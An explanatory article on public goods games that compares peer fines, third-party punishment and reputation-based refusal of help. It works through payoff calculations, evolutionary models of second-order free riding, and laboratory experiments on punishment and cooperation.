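# Direct and indirect punishment of defectors in public goods games: how to tell which sustains cooperation better

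## The game and the kinds of punishment to be compared

A public goods game is a simple model of a group project that benefits everyone, whether or not they help pay for it. Each player decides whether to put money into a common pot. The pot grows by a fixed factor, and then all the players get an equal share, including those who put in nothing. Economists run the game in laboratories with real money, and biologists and mathematicians use it to study how cooperation among unrelated people could have evolved. Fishing grounds, tax systems and public transport have the same structure, because each free rider leaves everyone else slightly worse off.

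Players who contribute nothing (defectors, or free riders) earn more than players who contribute, so cooperation tends to collapse unless free riding has consequences, such as punishment. Punishment is direct when it comes from people the defector has harmed, and indirect when it comes from others, usually because they know the defector's reputation. Researchers disagree about which works better, partly because they use the same words for different acts and measure success in different ways.

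### Four players and a pot

*Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* (Milinski, 2016) describes a public goods game with four players. Each can put €1 into the pot or keep it. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally among all four.

| Contributors | Pot after doubling | Share per player | Contributor's net gain | Defector's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | €8 | €2.00 | +€1.00 | none present |
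| 3 | €6 | €1.50 | +€0.50 | +€1.50 |
| 2 | €4 | €1.00 | €0 | +€1.00 |
| 1 | €2 | €0.50 | −€0.50 | +€0.50 |
| 0 | €0 | €0 | none present | €0 |

If the other three players all contribute, a player earns €1.00 by contributing and €1.50 by holding back. If the other three all hold back, the player loses 50 cents by contributing and nothing by holding back. Holding back is better by 50 cents whatever the others do, because a euro in the pot becomes two euros split four ways, and only 50 cents of that returns to the person who paid it. The same dilemma arises whenever the multiplier is larger than one and smaller than the number of players. The gap within a group is wider, with a defector ending up a full euro ahead of each contributor, since both get the same share and only the contributor paid for it.

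With two players, the game becomes the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does best by defecting although both would gain if both cooperated. In the version in *Punish or perish* (Sigmund 2007), each player can pay $1 to give the other $3. If both give, each gains $2, and if neither does, neither gains anything. Whatever the other does, a player ends up $1 better off by keeping the dollar. In models of this kind, c is the cost of helping and b is the benefit of being helped, so here c is 1 and b is 3. Much of the theory on indirect punishment uses such pairwise games, but the difference between pairs and groups matters more than it may seem, as the case of direct reciprocity below will show.

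Players in experiments usually start by contributing close to half of what they have, according to *Norm Enforcement* (Carpenter and Matthews, 2012), although the selfish choice is to contribute nothing. Contributions then fall quickly over later rounds.

### Holding on and getting started

Evolutionary game theory uses payoffs like these to predict what a whole population will end up doing. Players in the models don't have to reason. Each follows a strategy, which becomes more common if it earns more than the population average and rarer if it earns less. This may happen biologically, because better-off players leave more offspring, or culturally, because people copy whoever is doing well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) explains that the same equations serve for both. To get a strategy's share of the next generation, the standard rule multiplies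 its current share by its payoff and divides by the average payoff. In a large population where half the people contribute, everybody has a background income of €10, and groups of four form at random to play the €1 game, a contributor expects €10.25 and a defector €10.75. After one generation, contributors fall from 50% of the population to about 48.8%, and their share keeps falling because defectors always expect 50 cents more.

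A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone uses it, a few players who try something else earn less and die out. A stable strategy may still be unable to spread when only a few people use it. Suppose that after each round a player can pay €1 to take €3 away from someone else, as in one rule that Milinski describes, and that a population consists of contributors who fine every defector in their group. A single defector gains €1.50 from the pot but loses €9 to three fines, finishing at −€7.50, while contributors in groups without a defector earn €1 each, so defectors cannot spread. If a single punishing contributor instead enters a population of defectors, that player loses 50 cents on the pot and spends €3 on fining the others, while almost all the defectors in the population never meet a punisher and break even, so punishers cannot spread either. Whichever type is common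 stays common, so proving that punishment is stable does not explain how it became common.

Sigmund writes of punishers: "They cannot invade; and they can be invaded." The invaders are people who contribute but never punish. In a group with two punishers, one such person and one defector, all three contributors gain 50 cents from the pot, but the punishers each spend €1 on a fine. Henrich and Boyd (2001), in *Why People Punish Defectors*, call the contributors who don't punish second-order free riders. They explain that these players are so hard to get rid of because punishing defectors is itself a public good, which benefits everyone and costs only those who do it. In this second-order free-rider problem, fines become rarer as non-punishers multiply, until defection pays again and both types of cooperator lose out.

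If nobody ever defected, cooperators who punish and cooperators who don't would earn the same. But people sometimes defect, if only by accident, and punishers then earn less because they pay to punish. Current models still address this problem. *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns* (2026) models punishers who contribute and pay to fine every defector in their group. It analyses how the pot's multiplier must vary with the mix of players for cooperation to evolve and for second-order free riding to do less damage.

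Defectors can be punished indirectly by withholding help from them. *Indirect reciprocity can stabilize cooperation without the second-order free rider problem* (Panchanathan and Boyd, 2004) models players who shun free riders in later exchanges of help. In the model, this strategy is stable once common, against both defectors and cooperators who shun nobody, but it can't spread when rare among people who already help one another and ignore the public good. A reply, *Human cooperation*, questioned the claim in the 2004 paper's title.

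### Who punishes, and how

The comparison between direct and indirect punishment mixes two choices: who punishes, and what the punisher does. Keeping them apart gives four cases. Two more letters are useful here. When the punishment is a fine, α is what the punisher pays and β is what the punished person loses. (Other authors often write γ for the punisher's cost.)

| | Fine: punisher pays α, defector loses β | Withheld help: punisher saves c, defector misses out on b |
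|---|---|---|
| **Victim** (direct punishment) | Peer punishment: a cheated group member pays to cut the defector's earnings | Direct reciprocity: I stop helping you because you did not help me |
| **Bystander** (indirect punishment) | Third-party punishment: an outsider pays to cut the defector's earnings | Indirect reciprocity: I refuse to help you because you did not help others |

An experiment in *Indirect punishment and generosity towards strangers* (Ule, Schram and colleagues, 2009) gives example values for the columns. After seeing how a stranger had recently treated others, a participant could help the stranger, do nothing, or hurt them. Helping cost 200 units of the experiment's currency and gave the stranger 250. Hurting, or fining, cost 50 and took 250 from the stranger. Refusing to help an unkind stranger leaves the participant 200 better off than helping would, and the stranger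 250 worse off. Fining costs the participant 50 and leaves the stranger 500 worse off than being helped would, because a fined person gets no help either. In general, compared with being helped, a fined person is worse off by b + β and a refused person by b. A fine therefore harms the stranger more than a refusal does, and only the fine costs the punisher anything.

Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak (2009), in *Indirect reciprocity provides only a narrow margin of efficiency for costly punishment*, use "indirect reciprocity" for any response to what someone has done to others, including fines. They treat costly punishment as a form that direct or indirect reciprocity can take, not as a separate mechanism for the evolution of cooperation. In the four-way split, "indirect reciprocity" covers only giving and refusing help.

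In a public goods game, every member of the group loses when one of them holds back, so every member is a victim and a bystander has to come from outside the group. Carpenter and Matthews, for example, ran two groups of four side by side, each with its own pot, and let members of one group fine members of the other, paying one unit for every two taken away. Free riding in one group had no effect on what the other earned from its pot, so people who fined members of the other group were bystanders in the strict sense.

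Indirect punishment comes from people who deal with the defector later and know how the defector behaved. It can overlap slightly with direct punishment. In Panchanathan and Boyd's model, the people who later refuse help belong to the free rider's group, so they have lost money themselves. Their refusal is still indirect because they refuse anyone in bad standing, including someone who let down only another member of the group.

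In a public goods game, players cannot withhold help from a defector without also hurting the cooperators in the group. Sigmund asks whom you should reciprocate with if your group contains both a cooperator and a cheater. If one player in the group with three contributors retaliates by keeping the euro next time, the defector's gain drops from €1.50 to €1.00. But the gains of the two remaining contributors drop from 50 cents to nothing, so each of them loses as much as the defector. The retaliator's own gain rises from 50 cents to €1.00, and to the others the retaliation looks just like free riding. Ule and colleagues point out that punishment is the only action in a public goods game that can be aimed at one person, because every other action affects the whole group. Direct reciprocity therefore works in pairs and poorly in groups, and withholding help can discipline defectors in a public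 goods game only if the players also have some one-to-one exchange in which to refuse it.

### One name, several acts

The phrase "indirect punishment" covers at least three acts in the literature. For Panchanathan and Boyd, it means withholding help, as opposed to imposing a costly fine. For Ule and colleagues, it means a costly fine imposed by a bystander. *Indirect punishment can outperform direct punishment in promoting cooperation in structured populations* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2024) uses it for a fine on the neighbours of one's neighbours. In that paper's model, players sit on a grid and interact only with those next to them.

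Many psychologists and field researchers classify punishments more by how they are carried out than by who was harmed. Molho and Wu (2021), in *Direct Punishment and Indirect Reputation-Based Tactics to Intervene Against Offenses*, class physical and verbal confrontation as direct, and gossip and ostracism as indirect. They make this distinction because gossip can hide the punisher's identity and lowers the risk of retaliation, though it is worse at teaching offenders what they did wrong. Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach (2016), in *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations*, likewise call confronting a violator direct punishment and withholding help indirect punishment. Under this classification, a passer-by who tells off a stranger for dropping litter is punishing directly, although most economists would call the passer-by a third party.

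The claim that indirect punishment beats direct punishment can refer to quite unrelated findings, and an argument for one may not support another. The best-known advantage of indirect punishment is that it saves the punisher money. This is true of refusing help, but not of a bystander's fine or a fine on the grid, where the punisher pays just as a victim would. Whether indirect punishment carries a lower risk of revenge depends on whether the offender can find out who punished them, which none of the labels specify.

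### Two jobs for reputation

One use of reputation in these models is to help bystanders identify defectors to punish. Victims often don't need it because they experienced the loss themselves, but an outsider who knows nothing of a person's past has no reason to refuse them help or fine them. A simple measure of reputation is the image score, which rises by one point each time a person helps and falls by one each time they refuse. Others help only those whose score is positive.

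Whether punishing benefits the punisher may depend on reputation. If people think well of those who punish defectors and help them more readily afterwards, the extra help can make up for the cost of fining. Second-order free riders, who punish nobody, don't receive it. Even when people know who the defectors are, whether they think well of punishers depends on the assessment rule, the part of a social norm that determines which reputation an act earns. Among the norms that Ohtsuki and colleagues analysed, all those that keep fining stable give a good reputation to someone who punishes a person of bad reputation. Human subjects seem less approving of punishers. Milinski reports that people gain reputation by rewarding others, but that even justified punishment of defectors leaves their reputation unchanged. Refusing to help a defector can even harm a player's reputation. Under image scoring,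 a player who refuses to help a known defector still loses a point, and may be refused help later as a result.

A population can therefore have excellent records of who defected and still give bystanders no reason to spend money punishing them. Rewarding punishers generously works no better if the records are poor, because they may then punish the wrong people.

### What counts as beating

Researchers who claim that one form of punishment outperforms another have used three yardsticks, and the winner can change with the yardstick.

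The simplest measure of how well a punishment sustains cooperation is the share of players who cooperate or the average contribution. Wen and colleagues compare the share of cooperators in the population at the end of a simulation under each kind of fine.

Another measure is the range of conditions under which cooperation survives, for instance how unreliable information about reputations can become before defectors take over. A punishment that sustains cooperation under a wider range of conditions may still do no better than other methods, or do worse, in conditions where several methods work.

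Efficiency is the most demanding of the three. It is the average payoff of the whole population after subtracting the costs of punishing and being punished. In the €1 game with fines of €3, a group with one defector first gains €3 in total. If all three contributors fine the defector, they spend €3 and destroy €9 of the defector's money, which leaves the group at −€9. It would have had zero if nobody had contributed. Making up the loss takes three rounds of full cooperation. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025) gives such losses as the reason higher contributions need not mean higher welfare, and Milinski notes that experiments with fines do not usually show a net gain from the extra cooperation.

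Refusing help wastes less than fining. With the payoffs Ule and colleagues used, a refusal forgoes the 50 units of surplus that helping would have created (250 for the recipient, less 200 for the donor). A fine forgoes the same 50 and destroys another 300. These are losses per act, however. If everyone believes a threat, it may rarely have to be carried out, and then even a punishment that wastes a lot per act can waste little in total.

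In the model of Ohtsuki and colleagues, the better form of punishment depends on whether we compare the range of conditions under which cooperation is stable or how much the population earns. Fines can keep cooperation stable when information is too unreliable for refusal alone to do so. But wherever refusal is stable, the population earns more by refusing than by fining, and under some conditions a population that sustains cooperation with fines ends up poorer than one in which everybody defects.

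## Check whether victims who punish can hold off defectors

For fines within a group to sustain cooperation, defectors must end up worse off than contributors, and those who pay to impose the fines must not fall so far behind other contributors that they die out. Fines easily meet the first condition, but the second is much harder to meet, and theorists have tried several ways to solve this problem.

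### How many punishers a group needs

In a group of n players, each contributor pays c into a pot, which is multiplied by r and shared equally among everyone. If m players contribute, each player receives rcm/n. If k of the contributors also punish, each punisher pays α to take β from every one of the n − m defectors.

| Player | Payoff for one round |
|---|---|
| Contributor who doesn't punish | rcm/n − c |
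| Defector | rcm/n − kβ |
| Punisher | rcm/n − c − (n − m)α |

*Via Freedom to Coercion* (Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues, 2007) uses these payoffs for participants in its game, and later models build on them.

A player who contributes gets rc/n of the money back through the pot, so the net cost of contributing is c(1 − r/n). A player who defects saves that amount and pays k fines. Defection therefore stops paying when

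kβ > c(1 − r/n).

In the €1 game the net cost is 50 cents, so a single punisher with a €3 fine is enough. If the fine is only 20 cents, all three of the other players have to punish, because two fines total only 40 cents. In a group of 100 with the same doubled pot, the net cost rises to 98 cents, which five 20-cent fines can cover. Five punishers are enough in a group of any size, since the net cost never reaches €1. This is an advantage of fines, because Henrich and Boyd note that in models where players can only respond to defection by defecting, cooperation becomes unlikely once a group has more than about ten members.

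The calculation assumes that every punisher can see and fine every defector, and it leaves out what the punishers pay. A punisher pays α for each defector, which comes to α in a group with one defector and 99α in a group of 100 where nobody else contributes.

The table below shows how much this matters in the €1 game when each fine costs the punisher €1 and takes €3 from the defector. Players meet at random in groups of four, drawn from a large population of only punishers and defectors.

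| Share of punishers | Punisher's average gain | Defector's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | −€3.50 | €0 |
| 10% | −€3.05 | −€0.75 |
| 29.2% | −€2.19 | −€2.19 |
| 50% | −€1.25 | −€3.75 |
| 90% | +€0.55 | −€6.75 |
| Almost all | +€1.00 | −€7.50 |

Punishers earn more than defectors and spread only if they make up more than 29.2% of the population; otherwise they die out. The general tipping point is [c(1 − r/n) + (n − 1)α] / [(n − 1)(α + β)]. In very large groups it approaches α/(α + β), which is 25% here. So although five punishers can deter one defector in a group of any size, punishers must still be common before punishing earns more than defecting. Until they make up about 78% of the population, punishers lose money, and everyone would be better off if nobody contributed or fined.

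The top row shows a lone punisher. A heavier fine wouldn't help that player's strategy spread, because nearly all the defectors are in groups without a punisher.

### How punishers lose to other contributors

Suppose that punishers have become common, and that people who mean to contribute fail to do so 5% of the time. In a group of four, a punisher's three companions make an average of 0.15 mistakes per round, so the punisher spends an average of 15 cents a round fining them. A second-order free rider keeps those 15 cents and is otherwise in the same position.

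Suppose that everyone has the €10 background income and that strategies spread in proportion to what they earn, as before. If 1% of the population are contributors who don't punish and the rest are punishers, punishers take a little over 500 generations to fall to about 5.6%. Deliberate defectors can't spread until then. Below that share, a defector saves 50 cents by not contributing and expects to pay less than that in fines, so defectors multiply. The remaining punishers then have to pay to punish deliberate free riding as well as accidents, and they disappear faster. Once there are no fines, defectors replace the other contributors too.

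Fewer mistakes slow the punishers' decline but don't stop it. Heavier fines delay the return of defectors, because fewer punishers are then enough to deter them, but they don't reduce the punishers' disadvantage. Henrich and Boyd put that disadvantage at roughly the group size times the error rate times α, so it doesn't depend on the fine, β.

An obvious response is to also fine contributors who don't punish. This protects people who punish defectors, but someone has to pay for the additional fines, and anyone who fines defectors but not non-punishers has the advantage. Sigmund points out that further levels of punishment are also harder to maintain, because situations that would reveal a lax punisher become so rare that selection barely acts against lax punishers. He also reports that experiments had not found people punishing at these higher levels.

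### Repair one: keep the group together

A punisher gets nothing back in a single round for the money spent on fines. But if the group stays together and defectors start contributing after being fined, the punisher shares in the improvement. In the €1 game, a lone punisher loses €3.50 in the first round and gains €1 in each later round, so is ahead of the defectors in other groups from the fifth round on. Rare punishers can therefore spread if groups last at least five rounds. In a group of 100, one punisher would need about 100 more rounds to earn back the cost of fining everybody.

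The three companions do even better. They lose €2.50 in the first round and gain the same €1 afterwards, but never pay to punish. Once one person in a group punishes, a second punisher adds cost and achieves little. This limits how far punishment spreads in the first result of *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* (Boyd and Richerson, 1992). As Henrich and Boyd summarise it, punishment can increase at first if the punisher's private gain exceeds the cost, but only to a modest frequency.

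Boyd and Richerson's other result concerns people who punish defectors, punish those who don't punish defectors, and so on without end. Once this strategy is common, it is evolutionarily stable, because anyone who avoids the cost of fining others is fined in turn. The argument doesn't depend on the public good, which is why the title includes the words "or anything else". Suppose everyone must burn a euro each round, and in groups of four each of the others takes €3 from anybody who refuses. Burning the euro costs €1 and refusing costs €9, so everyone burns it, and nobody benefits. The proof therefore can't explain why people use punishment to enforce cooperation in particular. It also depends on a chain of punishment for which, as Sigmund says, there was little evidence.

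### Repair two: copy the majority

Henrich and Boyd assume that people copy whoever earns the most but also, to some extent, whatever is most common. In their model, the weights on these two tendencies add up to one. Conformity could sustain contributions without fines only if its weight exceeded one half. They consider that implausible, because no new practice could then spread, however useful it was.

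Much weaker conformity is enough to sustain punishment, because punishers earn only slightly less than other contributors when mistakes are rare. The weight on conformity only has to exceed about eα/β, where e is the error rate, α is what a fine costs the punisher and β is what it costs the target. With 5% errors and β three times α, this is about 1.7%.

If conformity is weaker still, another level of punishment can make up for it. Failures to punish occur only after someone has defected, so punishing them costs less, and the cost keeps shrinking with each added level. At some level, even very weak conformity outweighs it. People who fail to punish at the level below are then fined, which makes punishing at that level profitable, and so on down to ordinary contributions. This takes only a finite number of levels, whereas the strategy that Boyd and Richerson showed to be stable needs an infinite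 number. But people must still punish non-punishers whenever conformity is too weak to protect the first level by itself.

Conformity also protects defection when defection is common, which makes it harder for a few punishers to spread. Henrich and Boyd answer that once one group has settled on cooperation, its norms can spread to other groups by cultural group selection, in which the practices of more successful groups displace those of less successful ones. Punishers must still become established in that first group, though chance plays a larger role within a single group.

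### Repair three: let people stay out

Boyd and Mathew (2007) credited Hauert and colleagues with the first convincing account of how punishment could become established. Hauert and colleagues' model adds a fourth type of player, who declines to join the project and receives a small fixed income. The model draws groups of five from a population of 100. Contributing costs 1, the pot triples, a fine takes away 1 and costs the punisher 0.3, and staying out pays 1. Each player earns 2 if everyone in the group contributes and 0 if everyone defects, so staying out is better than mutual defection but worse than mutual cooperation.

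This lets punishers enter the population. Among defectors, those who stay out earn more and take over. Contributors can then enter, because one who volunteers alone still gets the fixed income and two who meet earn 2 each. Contributors who punish do just as well while they are rare, since almost no defectors are left to fine.

If contributors who don't punish take over instead, defectors then spread, people leave the game again, and punishers get another chance. Once punishers take over, defectors can't invade. Contributors who don't punish can still replace punishers by luck, but each one who appears has only a 1% chance of doing so.

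In the long run, the population consisted of punishers 72% of the time, other contributors 14%, people who stayed out 9% and defectors 5%. When participation was compulsory, defectors held the population essentially 100% of the time. When punishers also fined people for staying out, punishers held the population only 40% of the time, because such fines lower the payoff of punishers who enter a population of non-participants.

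The model relies on players being able to leave the game and still earn something, but Hauert and colleagues give the preservation of the climate as an example of a public good that nobody can leave. The model also has no accidental defections. Defectors appear only when a player occasionally tries a new strategy at random, so in a population of punishers, usually nobody has to spend anything on punishment. With the steady 5% error rate above, contributors who don't punish would have a constant small advantage and would presumably replace punishers sooner.

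Song, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Non-participant externalities reshape the evolution of altruistic punishment*, drop the assumption that people who stay out of the game have no effect on those who play. For example, a patient who switches to a private clinic shortens the queue at the public hospital, and an expert who leaves a knowledge-sharing group makes the group less useful. With the same fines and contribution cost as Hauert and colleagues, punishers made up at least half the population when the multiplier was about 2 or more. That threshold fell to about 1.4 when each non-participant helped the public good and rose to about 3 when each one harmed it.

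Cooperation can also collapse when staying out benefits the others in the group. With a multiplier of 3 and a payoff of 0.5 for staying out, punishers held 86% of the population when staying out had no side effects. When each person who stayed out added 1 to the pot, defectors held the whole population. For example, two defectors in a group with three non-participants share the 3 units added and get 1.5 each, three times the payoff for staying out. Staying out no longer beats defecting, so the population never fills with non-participants, which is the condition that lets punishers enter easily. In that setting, punishers prevailed only if the payoff for staying out was more than about 0.6.

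### Repair four: punish only with enough others

All the punishers discussed so far fine defectors whether or not anyone joins them. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010) argue in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* that real people rarely do this. Ethnographers describe villagers who gossip first, find out who agrees, and then act together.

In their model, groups of 18 stay together for 25 rounds on average. At the start, people can pay to signal that they are willing to punish. If enough others signal too, the punishers contribute and fine anyone who doesn't contribute. Otherwise, they defect like everyone else and lose only the cost of the signal. Players who don't signal begin to contribute once they have paid a fine. The total cost of fining a defector also falls as more punishers take part. Fining one defector would cost a lone punisher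 1.5 times as much as contributing, while four punishers would each pay about 0.09 times the cost of contributing, or 0.375 times in total.

Second-order free riders no longer ruin this arrangement. If a group has exactly enough punishers, one who stops punishing ends cooperation and ends up worse off, but if it has more than enough, one who stops saves money. These two effects balance at a mixture of types. If contributors who never punish enter, they replace the defectors in the mixture, and the share of punishers stays about the same. The signal has to cost enough that players don't gain by bluffing.

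A few punishers still can't spread if groups form at random, because signaling lowers their payoff and nobody responds. They can spread if group members are slightly related. Boyd et al. use a relatedness of 0.07, their rough estimate for human foraging bands. At that relatedness, punishers who needed at most three others to join them could invade when a contribution gave the group four times what the contributor gave up, but not when it gave only twice as much. Requiring at least four punishers in a group of 18 achieves about two thirds of the gains available with higher minimums.

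Of the four repairs, this one seems closest to how people behave in small communities, but it lets only cooperators organise. McCabe's *Coordinated Punishment Does Not Proliferate When Defectors Can Also Punish Cooperators* addresses that omission and finds that coordinated punishment does not spread once defectors can punish too. *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space* criticises most models more broadly for excluding antisocial strategies from the start, and instead allows every possible strategy in a public goods game with punishment.

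### When returns depend on who contributes

All of these models have a fixed multiplier. *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns* lets it vary with the number of contributors and punishers in the group. The paper assumes that people imitate each other almost at random and copy better-paid players only slightly more often. Under that assumption, only two values of the multiplier affect the long-run averages, the one in groups where everyone contributes and nobody punishes and the one in groups where everyone punishes.

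In a population of 100 playing in groups of five, where contributing costs 1 and there are no fines, contributors do better than chance only if the multiplier at full contribution exceeds about 5.2. If some contributors also pay 0.01 to take 0.1 from each defector, and the multiplier depends only on how many people contribute, these punishers do better than chance above about 4.3, while the threshold for the other contributors remains 5.2. Punishers also outnumber the other contributors in the long run at any multiplier, the reverse of the usual second-order free-rider problem.

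The results favor punishers far more than those of Hauert and colleagues' compulsory game. With that game's fine of 1 and cost of 0.3, the 2026 formulas put punishers ahead of defectors at any multiplier above 1, yet Hauert and colleagues found only defectors at a multiplier of 3. The difference most likely comes from how closely imitation follows earnings. When people copy nearly at random, the population drifts through every mixture of strategies, so the punishers' large advantage when they are common counts as much as their disadvantage when they are rare. When earnings matter more, a few punishers in a population of defectors almost never spread far enough to reach the tipping point.

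The 2026 model also gives groups of punishers a higher multiplier than groups of other contributors, so punishers can prosper even if fines are expensive. But the model's examples of varying returns are economies of scale and growth factors in cells, which depend on how much the group contributes. They don't explain why the multiplier should be higher when contributors are also willing to fine defectors.

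### What people do when they can fine each other

People pay to fine others even when they can't profit from it. The best-known evidence is an experiment published by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter in 2002, which Sigmund describes in his review. Groups played six rounds of a public goods game without fines and six with them. The experimenters formed new groups after every round so that no two people met twice. If a fine led a defector to cooperate in later rounds, the benefit therefore went to people other than the one who had paid for the fine.

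Without fines, average contributions began slightly above half of what players had and then fell, as usual. With fines, they began at close to 60% and quickly rose to almost 100%. But average income was usually lower in the rounds with fines. Sigmund expects this loss to shrink in a longer game as fines become rarer.

Fehr and Gächter attributed the fines to anger at free riders. That explains why a person punishes, but not why people who give up earnings out of anger haven't been replaced by calmer contributors. A six-round experiment is too short to settle this, since the models predict that punishers decline slowly when they are common.

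Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, adapted the design for 1,120 university students in 16 cities. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds. Each player received 20 tokens per round, and every token put in the pot returned 0.4 tokens to each member of the group. Keeping all 20 therefore earned a player 12 tokens more than contributing them. After seeing what the others had contributed, a player could spend up to 10 tokens on punishing any other member, who lost three tokens for each one spent. Four tokens spent punishing a complete free rider cancel the gain from free riding, and five leave the free rider worse off than if they had contributed everything.

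In some cities fines worked as well as the earlier experiments suggested, but in others they had no effect. The table gives average contributions, out of 20 tokens, for seven of the cities.

| City | Without fines | With fines |
|---|---|---|
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Nottingham | 6.9 | 15.0 |
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
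| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Fines raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities, though some of these increases were only weakly significant, and made no significant difference in the other five. Students in every city fined people who gave less than they did, and to a broadly similar extent. The cities differed much more in antisocial punishment, which Herrmann and colleagues define as fining someone who gave at least as much as the punisher. Students contributed less in cities with more antisocial punishment (rank correlation −0.90).

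In the payoff calculation, deterrence depends on the difference between the fines for defecting and the fines for contributing. If a full contributor expects others to spend two tokens on punishing them, a free rider has to expect more than six before contributing earns more. The models above that let people fine only defectors leave this out.

Revenge explains part of the antisocial punishment. Students didn't learn who had fined them, but those who had just been fined were more likely to punish high contributors in the next round, perhaps guessing that they were responsible. Fining cooperators was also more common in countries where the rule of law was weak and people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that private fines work best where formal law enforcement is already good. If so, fines are least reliable in places with no other way to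 enforce cooperation.

Another objection is that punishers may earn less. In *Winners don't punish* (2008), Anna Dreber, David Rand and colleagues had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could cooperate, defect or pay to punish in each round. A control group could only cooperate or defect. The option to punish increased cooperation but not the average payoff, and the people who earned the most tended not to punish. In Harvard's *Punishment doesn't earn rewards* (2008), Rand says punishment can set off a spiral of retaliation that hurts everyone.

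The correlation between punishing and low earnings doesn't prove that punishing lowered earnings. A player whose partner keeps defecting has more reason to punish and would earn little even without punishing. Dreber and colleagues also had people play in pairs, where direct reciprocity can replace fines, so players who did well there without punishing might not do so in a public goods game.

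## Check whether withheld help can do the same work

Players who pay to fine defectors earn slightly less than contributors who never fine anyone. Refusing help saves money, so it shouldn't have this weakness. Panchanathan and Boyd examined the idea in 2004 by adding a second stage to a public goods game, in which players can help one person at a time.

### The two stages

In their model, a large population splits at random into groups of n people. Each person first decides, once, whether to contribute to a group project. Contributing costs C and creates a benefit B, which the other n − 1 members share equally. C corresponds to the 50 cents that a contributor loses in the €1 game.

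The second stage is mutual aid. In each period, one randomly chosen member needs help, and each of the others can give that person a benefit b at a cost c to themselves. Another period follows with probability w, so the stage lasts 1/(1 − w) periods on average, or 20 periods if w is 0.95. Players then reproduce according to what they earned in both stages.

The model has three strategies. Defectors neither contribute nor help. Cooperators contribute and try to help everyone in need. Shunners contribute too, but they help only people in good standing.

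Everyone starts in good standing. People who don't contribute to the project lose it for life. Contributors who fail to help someone in good standing lose their own good standing until they help somebody. Refusing to help someone in bad standing doesn't affect a player's own standing. A player who intends to help fails with probability e, for instance because of illness, and the whole group knows about the failure.

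Failing to contribute must damage a player's standing more than failing to help once does. Suppose a player who didn't contribute lost good standing for only one period, in a group of 100 where b is 2 and e is 5%. The player would have a one in 100 chance of needing help in that period, and would then miss about 188 units of aid, an expected loss of 1.9. If contributing costs 5, the player would do better not to contribute.

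### When Shunners can hold off Defectors

A lone Defector among Shunners saves C and never gets any help. Shunners therefore resist Defectors if their net gain from mutual aid is greater than C:

((n − 1)/n) × ((1 − e)/(1 − w)) × (b − c) × (1 − we) > C.

The table gives the meaning of each part and its value for n = 100, b = 2, c = 1, e = 0.05 and w = 0.95.

| Part | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
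| (n − 1)/n | Acts of help that an average member gives, and receives, per period if nobody fails or refuses | 0.99 |
| 1 − e | Chance that a willing helper manages to help | 0.95 |
| 1/(1 − w) | Average number of periods | 20 |
| b − c | Net gain from giving and receiving one act of help | 1 |
| 1 − we | Share of help left after Shunners refuse people who recently failed to help | 0.9525 |

The last part comes from the standing rules. Everyone is in good standing in the first period, but from the second period on, there is a 5% chance that the person in need failed to help the time before.

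The left side is about 17.9. If C is 5, a Shunner finishes 12.9 units ahead of a lone Defector. With the other values unchanged, Defectors can invade if mutual aid lasts less than about 5.5 periods on average, because they then lose less by missing a few periods of help than they would by contributing.

Group size makes little difference. The threat is slightly stronger in large groups, at 17.9 units in a group of 100 compared with 13.6 in a group of four. But this assumes that each extra helper adds as much as the first. In the group of 100, the person in need gains 2 units from each of up to 99 helpers. Somebody who needs a lift to hospital, however, gains very little from a second offer. If only one person could usefully help in each period, an average member of the group of 100 would gain less than 0.2 units over all 20 periods, far too little to make contributing worthwhile.

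### Why refusing help pays

Shunners also have to resist Cooperators, who are this model's second-order free riders because they never punish anybody. Shunners do so whenever w, e and c are all above zero, because Cooperators keep helping people in bad standing, which lowers their own payoff by c each time and earns them nothing. In the example, a Cooperator ends up about 0.89 units behind a Shunner over the 20 periods.

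Errors therefore strengthen this punishment but weaken fines. Each accidental failure to help lets Shunners save money that Cooperators spend. Without mistakes, the two strategies would earn the same.

Errors make mutual aid less valuable, but with these numbers Shunners can still hold off Defectors until helpers fail about half the time. The person refused help bears the loss from each refusal. If Shunners never refused contributors who had accidentally failed to help, the average member would gain 18.8 units from mutual aid instead of 17.9.

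A Shunner's advantage over a Cooperator is small, so it depends heavily on two assumptions. One is that refusing a person in bad standing doesn't harm the refuser's reputation. Milinski describes an experiment that tested whether people judge refusals this way. Each group included one participant whom the experimenters had secretly told to refuse everyone. Others later refused the people who had turned this participant down almost as often as they would have if they had counted refusals and ignored the reasons. If a Shunner lost good standing for one period after a justified refusal, the Shunner would save about 1 unit but lose about 1.8 in expected help, and Cooperators would do better than Shunners.

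The other assumption is that finding out who is in good standing costs nothing. A Shunner needs this information, unlike a Cooperator. Averaged over 20 periods, the Shunner's advantage is about 0.045 units a period, so keeping track of everybody's record would have to cost less than that, which is under a twentieth of the cost of helping once. *Indirect reciprocity can overcome free-rider problems on costly moral assessment* (Sasaki, Okada and Nakai, 2016) addresses this problem with a model in which players who don't pay for the system that assesses reputations get a bad image in advance, and others then refuse to help them. This stabilises cooperation under a broad range of conditions, but people must be able to see who has paid.

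### Free riders in the mutual-aid stage

In *Human cooperation*, the 2005 reply to the 2004 paper that the first section mentioned, the political scientist James Fowler objected that the model left out people who contribute to the project and then free ride in the mutual-aid stage by helping nobody. If such players could do better than Shunners, the second-order problem would simply have moved to the mutual-aid stage.

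The standing rules already prevent this. A player who contributes 5 and never helps falls into bad standing in the first period and can expect about 1.9 units of help before then. The player therefore loses 3.1 over the two stages, not counting the benefit of other people's contributions. On the same basis, a Defector breaks even and a Shunner gains 12.9.

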